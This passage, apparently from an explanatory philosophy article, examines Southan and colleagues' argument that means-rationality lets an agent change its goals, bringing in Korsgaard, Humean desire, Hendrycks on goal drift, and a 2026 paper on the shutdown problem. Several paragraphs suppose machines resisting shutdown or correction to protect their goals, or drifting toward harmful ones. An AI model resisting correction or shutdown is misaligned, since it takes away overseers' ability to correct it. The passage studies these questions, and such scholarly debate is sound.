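Another commenter objected that Southan and colleagues had described a goal with no desire behind it. The commenter argued that someone who tells the boss that finishing a report is their goal, but doesn't want to finish it, is more or less lying. The commenter added that if having a goal means having some mechanism that makes its achievement more likely, that mechanism should also stop the agent from abandoning the goal. Southan agreed that this part of the argument needed more work and planned another paper on it.

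Korsgaard would partly agree with this commenter. She thinks that willing an end involves committing to it, so a person who would drop it at the first distraction never really willed it. But in her view, a person can make this commitment only by taking the end to be worth pursuing. A Humean can say that a strong enough desire about the future produces the same commitment, as it does in the top row of the table.

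*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a different gap in the argument from instrumental convergence. Staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. A machine might want both to make paperclips and to switch off when its owner asks. Similarly, if the machine also wants its owner to be able to correct it, protecting its desire for paperclips from change would serve one final goal at the expense of the other.

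### Freedom to change is not a reason to improve

Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality permits an agent to change its goals. They don't say that it favours one goal over another, and it is hard to see how it could. Their argument may therefore not reassure someone who fears a paperclip maximiser, since a machine that is free to give up paperclips is equally free to pursue thumbtacks instead, or to want more paperclips than before.

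The argument also applies to machines with good goals. Southan imagines Ally, an altruist who wants to treat everyone's interests as her own, Egon, who cares only about himself, and an AI that wants to destroy buildings. Southan doubts there is a good explanation of why any of them ought to protect their goals. So people who take some hope from the argument that the AI will lose interest in destroying buildings should also worry that a kind machine will lose interest in kindness. A reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks doesn't assume goals will stay fixed, and regards goal drift as a danger in itself. The hedonistic agent is no more reassuring, since it looks for goals that are easy to satisfy, and decent goals are often hard to satisfy.

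People usually have other reasons to keep or change their goals. Gandhi would have refused to become someone who wanted to murder people, because he thought murder was wrong. Southan accepts that a belief like this could give an agent a reason to protect its goals, but says that defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on it, because their thesis doesn't assume moral realism. Well-being can be another reason. If a woman's friendships make her life go better and she stops caring about them, she may have made a mistake even though she no longer minds, but a machine without well-being can't make that kind of mistake.

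A machine that was free to change its goals would become moral only if it also had ends-rationality and the reasons it responded to were moral ones. Korsgaard's argument doesn't by itself show that those reasons would be moral. Suppose she is right that nobody can be bound to take the means to an end without some principle about which ends to pursue. Egon has such a principle, to pursue whatever benefits Egon, and he can apply it consistently for the rest of his life. A Kantian also has to show that this principle is defective, perhaps by arguing that Egon can't coherently treat his own interests as reasons while denying that anyone else's are. Southan thinks that a pure egoist might want to remain one even if moral realism is true.
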